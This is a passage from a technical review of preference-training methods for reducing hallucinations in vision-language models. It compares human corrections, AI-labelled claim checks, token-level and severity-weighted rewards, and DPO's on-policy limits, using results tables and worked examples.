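CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, came closer to such a test. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model, to answer difficult questions about a document. Annotators chose the better of two answers to each question, marked passages they liked or disliked in both, and ticked reasons. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. The model then rewrote its own answer one disliked passage at a time, and each pair of consecutive versions became a preference pair.

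The rankings and the edits therefore came from the same model, prompts and annotators. Human judges compared answers from the trained models on 40 new prompts. CH-Wang and colleagues turned the judges' choices into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
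| Rankings of two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| First edit only | 277 | 1525 |
| Original against fully rewritten answer | 277 | 1612 |
| Single edits, reduced to the same number | 277 | 1620 |
| All single edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

With the number of pairs held equal, single edits led rankings by 155 points, equivalent to winning about 71% of comparisons. The human ratings are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points for the gap between rankings and the best method. An automatic judge with many more comparisons found a larger and clearer gap. This is better evidence for edits than the RLHF-V comparison, though the methods may also have differed in training loss, since each used whichever of four losses worked best for it.

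The size of the edit mattered less. Single edits and complete rewrites scored almost the same, although a complete rewrite spreads the credit over several changes. The benefit may come mostly from a preferred response that is better throughout, and less from knowing exactly which words changed.

Small edits also carry a risk, because CH-Wang and colleagues found that plain DPO on their single-edit pairs could make the model degenerate badly. DPO rewards only the gap between the two responses' probabilities, so its loss can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. When the responses are nearly identical, an update that makes one less probable tends to do the same to the other. CH-Wang and colleagues used a different loss for the edits. Yu and colleagues report no such collapse in their short training run, but it is worth watching for in longer runs or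 at higher learning rates.

Some evidence also suggests that the original, uncorrected text is worth keeping. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) used human corrections of machine translations. Before training, the model gave the corrected version a higher probability than the original in 57.8% of English-to-German test cases. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected versions significantly raised this percentage on the training data but not on new data. Training on pairs of original and corrected translations raised it to as much as 68.3% on the test set. This fits the argument that models need negative examples, but it measures which version the model gives a higher probability, not how well the model translates.

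### How long does a correction take?

Yu and colleagues report no annotation times, so their claim of efficiency covers labels and compute but not human effort. Studies of text provide some measurements of that effort.

In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, annotators took 419 seconds on average to rank two answers and 455 seconds to rank and mark them, only 9% longer. They made about ten marks per pair and ticked about 40 reasons, which would be hard to do in 36 extra seconds. Marking probably replaced some of the effort of choosing a winner, since annotators have to find the flaws in both answers anyway. Marking should also add little time for long image descriptions, because ranking them honestly already requires checking every claim against the image.

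In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people, most of them translation students, mark or correct errors in machine translations of talks. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Training on about 1,000 marked sentences improved the translation model as much as training on about 1,000 corrected ones on two of three automatic measures, and human raters saw little difference between the two trained models. Compared by total annotation time, marking was the better choice from about five and a half hours onwards.

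The location of the errors mattered surprisingly little in their experiment. When they replaced each set of corrections with a single weight for the whole sentence, based on the share of words the annotator had changed, scores did not fall on any of the three measures. This may not carry over to image descriptions, which are much longer than sentences and so spread the credit over more text. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that finer labels always teach a model more.

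When correcting, annotators often rewrote phrases that were already fine. They left only 0.3% of sentences untouched, compared with 26% when marking. In image descriptions, such needless edits would bring back the irrelevant wording differences that corrections are meant to remove. Kreutzer and colleagues also found that editors fixed obvious mistakes but missed errors of meaning in sentences that read smoothly. An annotator might similarly polish a description of a kitchen and overlook the clock. However, annotators agreed more about how much of a sentence to correct than about how much to mark (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 against 0.20).

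Having annotators mark errors and a model rewrite them, as CH-Wang and colleagues did, would avoid most of the extra time. It worked for them because the model had the source document and the annotator's complaint. An image model that has misread a clock may misread it again, even after a person has marked the time as wrong. For errors of perception, a human correction supplies information that the model may lack, so the extra time is more useful than it is in translation. None of these studies timed corrections and rankings of the same image descriptions, so the eleven-to-one threshold remains untested. A ratio that high seems unlikely if ranking already requires careful checking.

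### Scores and written reasons on a larger scale

Another way to collect richer feedback is to keep the ranking and ask people to explain it. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for 30,000 questions about images, videos and safety. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored responses from several large models for helpfulness, accuracy and ethics, ranked them and briefly wrote down why. This produced over 120,000 ranked pairs. If all the responses were bad, annotators wrote a correct one. If all were equally good, they inserted an error into one to create a worse version.

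This is slow work. In one passage, the paper reports an average of more than eight minutes for a question with long responses, and in another, six minutes. An image question had up to four responses, so with four, even the higher figure is about two minutes per response, including the scores and reasons.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues used the annotators' written reasons to train a reward model that first writes a critique of a response and then scores it. The reasons were short, so GPT-4o expanded them into fuller critiques for training, with instructions not to add new judgements. The researchers measured how often the reward model agreed with the human ranking on 170 held-out pairs.

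| Reward model | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Scores only, no critique | 75% |
| Critiques learned from the human notes | 79% |
| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% |
| Given the human notes during the test | 93% |

Training on reasons therefore added about ten points, or 17 pairs. Accuracy rose most for long responses, from 70% to 100%, but fell from 79% to 71% for short answers. The last row shows that scoring works well when the critique is right, so most of the remaining errors come from critiques that miss something. On the hallucination part of a separate benchmark, the same reward model scored 50.5, well below GPT-4o's 67.6, so the advantage may not extend far beyond data like its own.

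The models trained on this dataset improved in conversation and safety but hallucinated almost as often. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.5%, although its score on the same benchmark rose from 3.22 to 4.08. The share of its descriptions with a false object fell from 44.0% to 41.7%. LLaVA-RLHF had also improved ratings without reducing hallucinations, using a dataset less than a tenth of the size.

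This does not show that detailed feedback fails to reduce hallucination, because very little of the detail reached the policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained it with DPO on whole-response pairs and used the reward model only to adjust $\beta$ for each pair. With $\delta$ as the difference between the two rewards and their default settings, the adjustment is

$$\beta(\delta) = 0.1\,\big(1 + 0.5\,(1 - e^{-0.5\,\delta})\big)$$

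so a pair with a clear winner gets a $\beta$ of at most 0.15 instead of 0.1. If an annotator wrote that a response gave the wrong time, the note could make that pair count somewhat more, but it could not direct the training to the words "3:00". Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods leave much of their annotation unused.

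## Can models check the facts in place of people?

Human corrections seem to work best on the model whose mistakes they correct, so each new model needs a new round of annotation. If another model did the checking, new labels would require only compute. But multimodal models hallucinate, and a model that describes images unreliably seems unlikely to check other models' descriptions accurately.

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this problem by asking the labelling model many small questions instead of one large one. RLHF-V, which Tianyu Yu also led, used human corrections, and *RLAIF-V* replaces them with feedback from openly available models.

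### From a description to yes/no questions

Training runs in rounds, each with 4,000 prompts:

1. The model in training writes several responses to each prompt. Only the random seed changes, so the responses share a style and differ mainly in content.
2. A small text model, Llama 3 8B, splits each response into claims and leaves out opinions.
3. The same text model turns each claim into a question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
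4. A multimodal model, the labeller, receives the image and each question separately. Its output gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no".
5. If "no" is more probable, the claim counts as rejected. A response's score is minus its number of rejected claims, $S = -n_{\text{rej}}$.
6. Two responses to the same prompt form a preference pair if their scores differ. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt. They also drop pairs in which the preferred response is too short, so that the average difference in length stays below one word.
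7. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the trained model writes the responses for the next round.

Four rounds use 16,000 prompts and produce at most 32,000 pairs. On eight A100 GPUs, collecting the data for a 7-billion-parameter model took 48 hours and training took 6. Sampling and checking responses therefore took almost 90% of the total time.

Suppose the model being trained wrote descriptions A and B of the kitchen, and the short description C, "A kitchen with two chairs". The table compares a perfect labeller with one that accepts any time on the clock.

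| Description | Claims | Rejected by a perfect labeller | Rejected by a labeller that can't read the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong time) | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| B (invented person) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C (short, all true) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the perfect labeller, A and B tie and form no pair. C beats both, but it has only 5 words, while A has 27 and B has 17, so the length filter would probably drop those pairs. The model would then learn nothing from this image. With the labeller that can't read the clock, A beats B. Training on that pair would discourage the model from inventing people, but it would also make "3:00" more probable.

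### What a count of errors ignores

The count weighs a misread clock and an invented person equally. True claims add nothing to the score, so C scores higher than A even though A says much more about the room. The count also ignores the labeller's confidence, so a claim rejected at 51% counts the same as one rejected at 99%.

A less obvious problem comes from true claims that the labeller rejects by mistake. Suppose it rejects false claims with probability $c$ and true ones with probability $f$. A response with $m$ claims, $k$ of them false, then has an expected count of

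$$\mathbb{E}[n_{\text{rej}}] = c\,k + f\,(m-k) = f\,m + (c-f)\,k$$

The term $f\,m$ penalizes every claim, true or not. If $c = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, an entirely true description with 20 claims has an expected count of 1.0, the same as a five-claim description with one invented person. The length filter limits this bias, but it balances the number of words, not the number of claims, so a vague response can still beat a specific one of the same length.

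Yu and colleagues also tried dividing the number of errors by the number of claims, which did worse. This would break the tie between A (one error in eight) and B (one in five), but people agreed with only 83.3% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% for the plain count. After training, 27.1% of descriptions on Object HalBench had a false object, compared with 13.3% for the plain count. One likely reason is that adding safe statements lowers a response's share of errors, so two errors among 20 claims score better than one among eight.

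### Does splitting responses into claims help?

To test the effect of splitting responses, Yu and colleagues had the same labeller, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, score the quality of each whole response instead. They also tried a smaller labeller, OmniLMM 12B, and the existing dataset VL-Feedback, in which GPT-4V had rated responses from a mixture of models. The model they trained was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 54.5% on Object HalBench before this training.

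| Source of the labels | Pairs that people agreed with | Responses with a false object after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V, whole responses (VL-Feedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole responses | 66.7% | 53.1% |

Training on LLaVA-NeXT's scores for whole responses brought almost no improvement, while training on its labels for individual claims cut the number of responses containing hallucinations by more than half. A model that can't rank two long descriptions can apparently still answer most questions about single claims.

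The agreement figures count a pair as agreed if people found the response the labeller preferred better than the other or equally good. If people call a share $t$ of pairs ties, a labeller that picks at random will reach an agreement rate of $t + (1-t)/2$. With a third of the pairs tied, that is 66.7%, the same as the figure for whole-response scoring, so those labels may have been no better than chance.

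The sample may also have been small. The agreement rates for the four versions of the method (96.7%, 90.0%, 83.3% and 66.7%) would match 29, 27, 25 and 20 pairs out of 30. If the samples were that size, the gap between 29 and 20 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 29 and 27 could be. The Object HalBench results are therefore stronger evidence than the agreement rates.

The two prompts also differed in their criteria. The whole-response prompt listed several, including helpfulness, while the claim questions were only about truth. Part of the gain could come from dropping the other criteria, since Object HalBench doesn't measure them. Limiting the whole-response prompt to false statements would have made the comparison cleaner.

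GPT-4V's labels agreed with people slightly more often than OmniLMM's did, but training on them produced a worse model. Accurate labels are evidently not enough, and the next experiment varies the source of the responses.

### Same-source pairs against human corrections

Yu and colleagues compared three ways of training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset. The first version learned from the original human corrections. The second learned from pairs in which LLaVA had written both responses and LLaVA-NeXT had checked their claims. The third used the same AI-labelled pairs but replaced each preferred response with the human-corrected text.

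| Preferred response | Rejected response | Responses with a false object | Yes/no accuracy on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Original text from another model | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA's own | LLaVA's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Human correction | LLaVA's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |

The human-corrected text was more accurate than LLaVA's own responses, but using it as the preferred response gave much worse results. Yu and colleagues suggest that it introduced shallow differences in style, which the model learned instead of the facts.

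The scores of 28.5 for AI labels and 10.1 for human labels are not a fair comparison, because the human corrections addressed mistakes made by models other than LLaVA-1.5-7B. The released RLHF-V dataset contains responses from five models, led by Muffin (38.7%) and the first LLaVA (28.8%), and none from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yu and colleagues also compared the models' scores across the eight question types of MMHal-Bench. LLaVA-1.5's strengths and weaknesses had almost no correlation with Muffin's (−0.09) or the first LLaVA's (−0.08). Each score is based on only 12 questions, so the correlations are rough, but they also suggest that the models make different mistakes. In a fair comparison, people and models would check the same LLaVA-1.5 responses.

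In another of their results, pairs that OmniLMM had both written and labelled also reduced hallucination in four other models, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. So the model being trained doesn't always have to write the responses. It may matter more that both responses in a pair come from the same source.

### Rewards for segments and tokens

RLAIF-V checks individual claims but then adds the results into one score and trains on whole responses. If description A loses to a better one, the pair doesn't show that the clock was the reason. Other researchers have tried to make the reward indicate where the error is.

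Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, use models to check facts and then apply reinforcement learning. ChatGPT breaks each segment of a sentence into facts about which objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate to each other. LLaVA-1.5 then checks each fact against the image. A segment counts as wrong in a category if any of its facts in that category fails the check. Jing and Du use these labels to train three reward models, one per category, each of which makes a prediction at the last token of every segment.

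During PPO, each segment's last token receives a penalty equal to the weighted sum of the three predictions. In description A, the penalty would fall on the last token of "the clock on the wall reads 3:00", not on later text. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. The ablations on MMHal-Bench measure each reward model's contribution.

| Reward during PPO | Hallucination rate | Score (0 to 6) |
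|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 67% | 1.76 |
| One reward model for whole responses | 60% | 2.41 |
| Attributes and relations only | 56% | 2.31 |
| Objects and relations only | 45% | 2.56 |
| Objects and attributes only | 44% | 2.64 |
| All three | 36% | 3.09 |

Moving from one reward to three removed hallucinations from about 23 of the 96 answers. As in the text experiment by Wu and colleagues, the placement of the reward and the number of error types changed together. The benefit was much smaller for image captions. The share of captions with a false object was 7.0% both without reinforcement learning and with the single reward, and 6.2% with all three.

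Finer rewards add to training complexity, one of the original complaints, because they use more reward models. These models use a 13-billion-parameter architecture, so three separate copies would take 78 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, in addition to the memory for the policy, reference and value models.

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) label individual tokens in *TLDR*. Doing this by hand would be very slow, so they create the errors themselves. They start with captions that should be correct and have a text model, Llama 3.1 70B, make one small change to each, such as "left" to "right", one duck to four, or a dog to a cat. Comparing the two versions shows which tokens are wrong. The data include more than 120,000 captioned images and altered answers to short questions.

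The reward model is a multimodal model whose last layer outputs one number per token instead of a word. If $H_k$ is the vector for token $k$, the probability that the token is correct is $\sigma(h(H_k))$, where $h$ is a single linear layer. Training minimizes the error on every token. For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained the same network on the same data with one label per response.

The extra labels slightly improved accuracy in judging whole responses, from 81.1% to 83.1% with PaliGemma-3B as the base and from 86.7% to 88.2% with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Token-level accuracy was 98.6% and 98.9%, but more than 95% of tokens are correct, so a model that labeled every token correct would also score above 95%. Average precision for finding the wrong tokens, a stricter measure, was only 41.3 and 45.7 out of 100.

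The test errors were also artificial. In 100 real captions from each of three other models, human checkers found missed errors in 9% to 11% of sentences. Fu and colleagues present token-level DPO and PPO as future uses of the reward, so their main results show that it can find errors but don't show whether training a policy against it works.

### Weighting errors by severity

In the kitchen example, annotators disagreed about how many points to subtract for each error. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to rate the severity of each error instead. GPT-4 or GPT-4V checks a response sentence by sentence and gives each hallucination a type, a reason and a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (an error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene). For descriptions, GPT-4 uses human annotations of the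 image's objects and their relationships.

An open model trained on this feedback then takes over as the detector. It lists the errors in new responses, and a LLaVA model rewrites the responses using that list. The rewritten version becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. The loss, HSA-DPO, multiplies the rejected side by the average severity $\bar S$ of its sentences, counting correct sentences as 0:

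$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \bar S \,\log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Description A has one correct sentence and one with a minor error, so $\bar S = 0.5$. Description B has one correct sentence and one with an invented person, so $\bar S = 1.5$. At the start of training, the push against B is therefore three times as strong as the push against A.

Averaging over sentences weakens this ordering. An invented person in a ten-sentence description gives $\bar S = 0.3$, which is lower than the value for the misread clock in A. The weight also affects correct text. In plain DPO, an opening shared by both responses cancels out, but here a fraction $1 - \bar S$ of it remains. When $\bar S$ is 1.5, this fraction is negative, so the loss lowers the probability of the true opening.

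Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to measure their effects on LLaVA-1.5.

| Training | Object HalBench: responses with a false object | AMBER: responses with a false object | AMBER: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without a list of errors | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Coarse GPT-4V feedback | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Detecting, then rewriting, with plain DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
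| The same with severity weighting | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the detector. When the rewriting model had no list of errors, training barely helped, probably because the model left most of the errors in place. Coverage fell by more than three points with the detector. Severity weighting removed false objects from about four more of the 300 Object HalBench responses. It was intended to make the remaining errors less serious, but GPT-4V's average severity rating fell only from 0.65 to 0.60 on a scale of 0 to 3.

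Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 pairs at $600 with their pipeline, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $4,800 with human annotators. Their human estimate starts at 20 seconds per example, far less than studies of careful annotation have measured, so the real saving could be larger.

### Checking the rewritten responses

A model that rewrites a response to correct detected errors may leave an error in place, add a new one or delete something true. Choosing between two existing responses avoids these risks. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) name the risks of rewriting in *Beyond Seeing* and screen the 8,386 pairs that the HSA-DPO project released.

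Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini checked each pair of responses against its image. The rubric required the preferred response to be clearly better grounded in the image, keep the essential true content and add no important hallucination. A pair passed if either model approved it. If neither did, LLaVA-1.5-7B tried to repair the preferred response, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the repair. The process ran twice, once with the rubric alone and once with two worked examples added.

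| | Rubric alone | Rubric with two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs rejected | 568 (6.8%) | 1,254 (15.0%) |
| Repairs attempted | 473 | 1,063 |
| Repairs approved | 244 (52%) | 746 (70%) |

Two short examples more than doubled the rejections, so neither 6.8% nor 15.0% is a reliable estimate of how many pairs are bad. The judges could also reject a pair because the rewrite had lost true content or was not clearly better, and Alqahtani and colleagues do not count these reasons separately. No person checked the verdicts. The either-judge rule is lenient, since a bad pair stays in if one model misses the problem. Still, the audit suggests that a noticeable minority of the rewrites are doubtful, and that a model asked to repair them often fails, at least according to another model's verdict.

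Removing or repairing these pairs made no clear difference when Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the full set and on both cleaned sets.

| Training data and loss | Pairs | Object HalBench: responses with a false object | AMBER: responses with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.0% | 35.9% |
| All pairs, plain DPO | 8,386 | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| All pairs, HSA-DPO | 8,386 | 38.0% | 25.1% |
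| Cleaned with the rubric alone | 8,062 | 36.0% | 25.5% |
| Cleaned with rubric and examples | 7,874 | 40.3% | 26.9% |

If the test used the usual 300 images, the best and worst of the trained versions differ by 13 responses. The version trained on the more heavily cleaned set did worse. Each version was trained only once, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

The two cleaned versions also used a different loss, which subtracts a severity margin inside DPO. With their settings, the margin shifts the quantity inside $\sigma$ by at most 0.05. At the start of training, this makes the gradient for the most severe errors only about 2.5% larger than for an error of zero severity. The margin could hardly have affected the results, so these two runs provide little evidence about severity weighting.

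The HSA-DPO row is more informative because it uses the released pairs and the original form of weighting, and it shows no advantage over plain DPO. The overall improvement, from 53.0% to 38.0%, was also much smaller than the original paper's, from 46.3% to 5.3%. Alqahtani and colleagues trained small adapters for one pass through the data and warn against comparing their scores with published ones, so this is not a failed replication, but it does mean the 5.3% depends on more than the pairs and the loss.

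### Does the labeller pass on its blind spots?

The main objection to AI feedback is that a model can't correct errors it can't detect. If the labeller reads a clock showing 11:20 as 3:00, it will reject the true time and approve the false one, and each round of training will make the mistake more likely. Using the same model as writer and labeller should be the worst case, because it will miss the same errors when labelling that it makes when writing.

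Yu and colleagues ran this test with OmniLMM 12B, which labelled its own responses. The share of its descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench. Human judges found hallucinations in 35.6% of its 146 responses on MHumanEval, down from 52.7%, a drop of 25 responses. Because people judged these responses, the model can't merely have learned to satisfy its own labels.

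The improvement makes sense if many hallucinations occur even though the model perceives the image correctly. For example, a model may write that a person is sitting at the table because kitchen descriptions often mention people, yet answer "no" when asked directly whether anyone is there. In that case, self-labelling can make the model's descriptions match what it already recognizes. Jing and Du give a similar reason for trusting a multimodal model's judgments on single facts, since short answers tend to contain fewer hallucinations than long ones.

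Two other results fit this explanation. OmniLMM described images far more accurately after training, but its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose only from 86.5% to 88.0%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on labels from LLaVA-NeXT 34B, hallucinated less than its labeller on MHumanEval (44.5% against 53.4%), so a model's labels can evidently train another model to meet a standard that the labeller's own descriptions don't.

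The trained model can also score its own responses when it answers users. DPO implies a reward for each response, $\beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$, which Yu and colleagues divide by the number of tokens because the raw sum favours short responses. Choosing the best of 16 responses by this score lowered OmniLMM's hallucination rate on MHumanEval further, from 35.6% to 29.5%.

The objection still holds for errors of perception. After self-labelling, 52 of the 146 responses still contained a hallucination. To save money, Yu and colleagues had people judge only whether each response contained one, so the results don't show which kinds of error remained. If the explanation above is right, self-labelling should have removed most of the errors that OmniLMM could recognize and left those it gets wrong both when answering and when labelling.

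In the experiment on LLaVA, the smaller labeller produced a worse model, so the quality of the checker does limit the result. Those blind spots may include actions and relations between objects. Xiao and colleagues found little improvement on either, which they attribute partly to a shortage of such errors in their data and partly to their difficulty. Spatial relations were also the weakest category for Fu and colleagues' token-level reward model. Two unrelated checkers that are weak in the same area would tend to approve the same false claims, so a second AI judge may add less protection than expected.

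Blind spots can also distort evaluation. Fu and colleagues found that training the token-level reward model improved the multimodal model underneath it. PaliGemma's rate of hallucinated tokens fell from 4.44% to 0.17%, but the token-level reward model also measured this rate. Training and testing with the same kind of checker will miss the same errors. Gains on separate benchmarks were smaller, with accuracy on a counting test rising from 69.2% to 71.7%.

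Even an imperfect checker can help another model or a person find errors. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the reward model flagged 25 of 800 captions by GPT-4V. When GPT-4V was given the suspect words, it improved 12 of the 25, by human judgement, and made two worse. When asked to correct the captions without that information, it improved two and made two worse. Three annotators took an average of 33 seconds to fix a caption with the suspect words marked, compared with 111 seconds when they knew only that something was wrong.

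Human labels can also improve on AI feedback alone. Yu and colleagues got fewer false objects when they added the RLHF-V corrections to their own pairs, even though people had written those corrections for other models' answers. Sending people only the claims for which the labelling model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities would be cheapest, but it would miss the model's worst weaknesses, because a model that misreads a clock may give the wrong time a high probability.

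## What is lost when DPO replaces reinforcement learning?

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs. It still uses a reference model, but it needs no reward model, value model or sampling during training. Dropping the reward and value models would have removed about two thirds of the weights used to train LLaVA-RLHF. The pairs never change, so someone running DPO can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance and then unload that model.

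DPO removes the separate reward model, which can score responses no annotator has seen, and the sampling during training, which exposes the model's current mistakes. Suppose training stops a model from inventing people in pictures of kitchens, but it starts inventing kettles. PPO would sample descriptions with kettles in them, and an accurate enough reward model would penalize them. DPO would keep training on old pairs about people. RLAIF-V limits this problem by collecting new pairs in each of its four rounds.

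A fixed set of pairs can also differ from the model's own outputs from the start of training, if a person or another model wrote the preferred responses. The DPO loss also doesn't force the policy to use the image when it learns which response is preferred.

### Can DPO teach what the model would never write?

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that no policy trained with DPO's objective can ever learn a preferred response whose probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is near zero. They call a response on-policy if this probability is above some small threshold. DPO shares its objective with standard RLHF, including the KL penalty. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ approaches zero for some response while the trained policy gives it a positive probability, the KL divergence grows without limit.

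The limit is correct, but the divergence approaches it very slowly. Suppose training raises one response from probability $q$ to $p$ and scales all the others down in proportion. The divergence is then

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The table gives its value in nats (natural-log units) for $q = 10^{-20}$, along with the reward that would make the increase worthwhile. The formula for the best policy multiplies reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which determines how far this response's reward must exceed that of all the others.

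| Final probability | KL divergence | Reward lead needed, $\beta = 0.1$ | Reward lead needed, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 nats | 4.1 | 20.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 nats | 4.4 | 21.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.3 nats | 4.6 | 23.0 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 4.6 points means that people prefer the response 99% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yang and colleagues use, that lead would be enough to raise a response's probability from $10^{-20}$ to one half. With $\beta = 0.5$, the lead would have to be 23 points, which no realistic set of labels could support. How hard the learning is therefore depends on $\beta$. "Never" holds only in the limit of zero probability, which doesn't occur because a language model's output layer gives every token some positive probability.

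The probability of a whole response is also a poor test of whether it is on-policy. If a model writes 80 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.56, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-20}$, even though the model has just written it. How surprising the individual tokens are is a more useful measure. If the model gives "11:20" a 1% chance when stating the time, raising that to 90% adds about 3.8 nats of KL divergence at that point. A minimal correction introduces only a few such unlikely tokens and leaves the rest of the model's text unchanged.

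Yang and colleagues add that the problem arises only with DPO, because PPO trains on the policy's own samples. But PPO applies the same penalty, and it can't reinforce an answer the policy never samples. If a model reads a clock correctly once in a million attempts, a run like LLaVA-RLHF's, with at most 290,000 responses across all its prompts, would probably never produce the right answer. A correction supplies that answer directly, but it is off-policy data, which PPO doesn't learn from.

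### Why training can stop too early

A separate part of the argument holds up better. Write $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$ for the reward that DPO implies. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It depends on how much the probabilities have changed since training began, not on how high they are now. Suppose training raises the preferred response's probability from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$ and leaves the rejected one's unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied reward is $0.1 \ln 10^{10} \approx 2.3$, and the factor drops from 0.5 to 0.09. With $\beta = 0.5$, it drops to 0.00001. The model would still almost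 never write the preferred response, but DPO would have nearly stopped training the model to produce it.

A few surprising words in a correction can satisfy the DPO loss long before the model would write them, because the probability of unlikely text can increase by a larger factor. A token with probability 0.9 can become at most 1.11 times as likely, while one with probability 0.001 can become a thousand times as likely.

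Yang and colleagues tested their argument on 200 responses that GPT-4V had revised heavily. DPO alone hardly changed the average log-probability of the tokens in these responses. This result is consistent with training that stops early, since even a rise of 0.1 in the average makes a 100-token response 22,000 times as likely. It is also consistent with slow training, since they ran DPO at a peak learning rate of one millionth, a twentieth of the rate for the fine-tuning they compare it with.

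Their measurements of KL divergence on the 7B model support the same conclusion. DPO alone moved the model 0.039 nats per token from its starting point. When they first fine-tuned the model on the revised responses, which made those responses on-policy, DPO moved it only 0.025 nats per token from the fine-tuned version. Since DPO changed the model little even with on-policy data, the small change without fine-tuning is weak evidence that off-policy data was the obstacle.

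### Injected errors, corrections and self-generated pairs

Yang and colleagues use the on-policy idea to sort earlier methods by where their pairs came from.

| Source of the pair | Methods | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A correct response and a copy with planted errors | POVID, HALVA | The model may not make those errors itself |
| The model's response and an expert's correction | RLHF-V, HA-DPO, HSA-DPO | The corrected text may be off-policy |
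| Two responses from the model | RLAIF-V | Both may contain the same error |

In the kitchen example, a planted error might turn the table into a piano. The model would hardly ever make that mistake, so penalizing it would teach little. But if the model reads the clock as 3:00 in every description it writes, choosing between two of those descriptions can't teach it that the clock shows 11:20. Researchers still use planted errors because these let them choose what to teach. *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026) tries to make planted errors harder to rule out by keeping them close to the correct answer, with mistakes about spatial relations or fine details.

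Published results partly match this sorting by the source of the pairs. On AMBER, 34.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained a false object. Yang and colleagues measured 34.3% after POVID, 35.6% after HA-DPO and 16.2% after RLAIF-V. These methods also differ in their labellers, the amount of data and the number of rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pairs' source. HSA-DPO fits less well because it trains on corrections, yet its rate with the 13B model was 13.4%, close to the best in the comparison. A LLaVA model wrote those corrections, so they may have been nearly on-policy.

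An experiment in RLAIF-V provides better evidence. With the same prompts and rejected responses, LLaVA hallucinated far more after training when the preferred responses were human-corrected text than when LLaVA had generated them itself.

### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

The remedy, OPA-DPO (for on-policy alignment), combines expert corrections with on-policy training. It has four steps:

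1. The model writes a response to each of 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V dataset.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the response and a reference answer, which is the response that RLAIF-V had preferred. It scores each sentence and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on both the reference answers and the corrected responses makes them more probable.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference model. The reference answer and the correction each serve as the preferred response, against the model's original text.

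The third step is supervised fine-tuning, which has no KL penalty, so it can move the model as far as the data require. DPO then measures drift from the fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended something similar for preference pairs generated by a model that is unavailable. Lowering $\beta$ would be a simpler way to loosen the penalty, but the published ablations don't vary it.

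The ablations do separate the two training steps.

| Training | 7B: AMBER responses with a false object | 7B: coverage | 13B: AMBER responses with a false object | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
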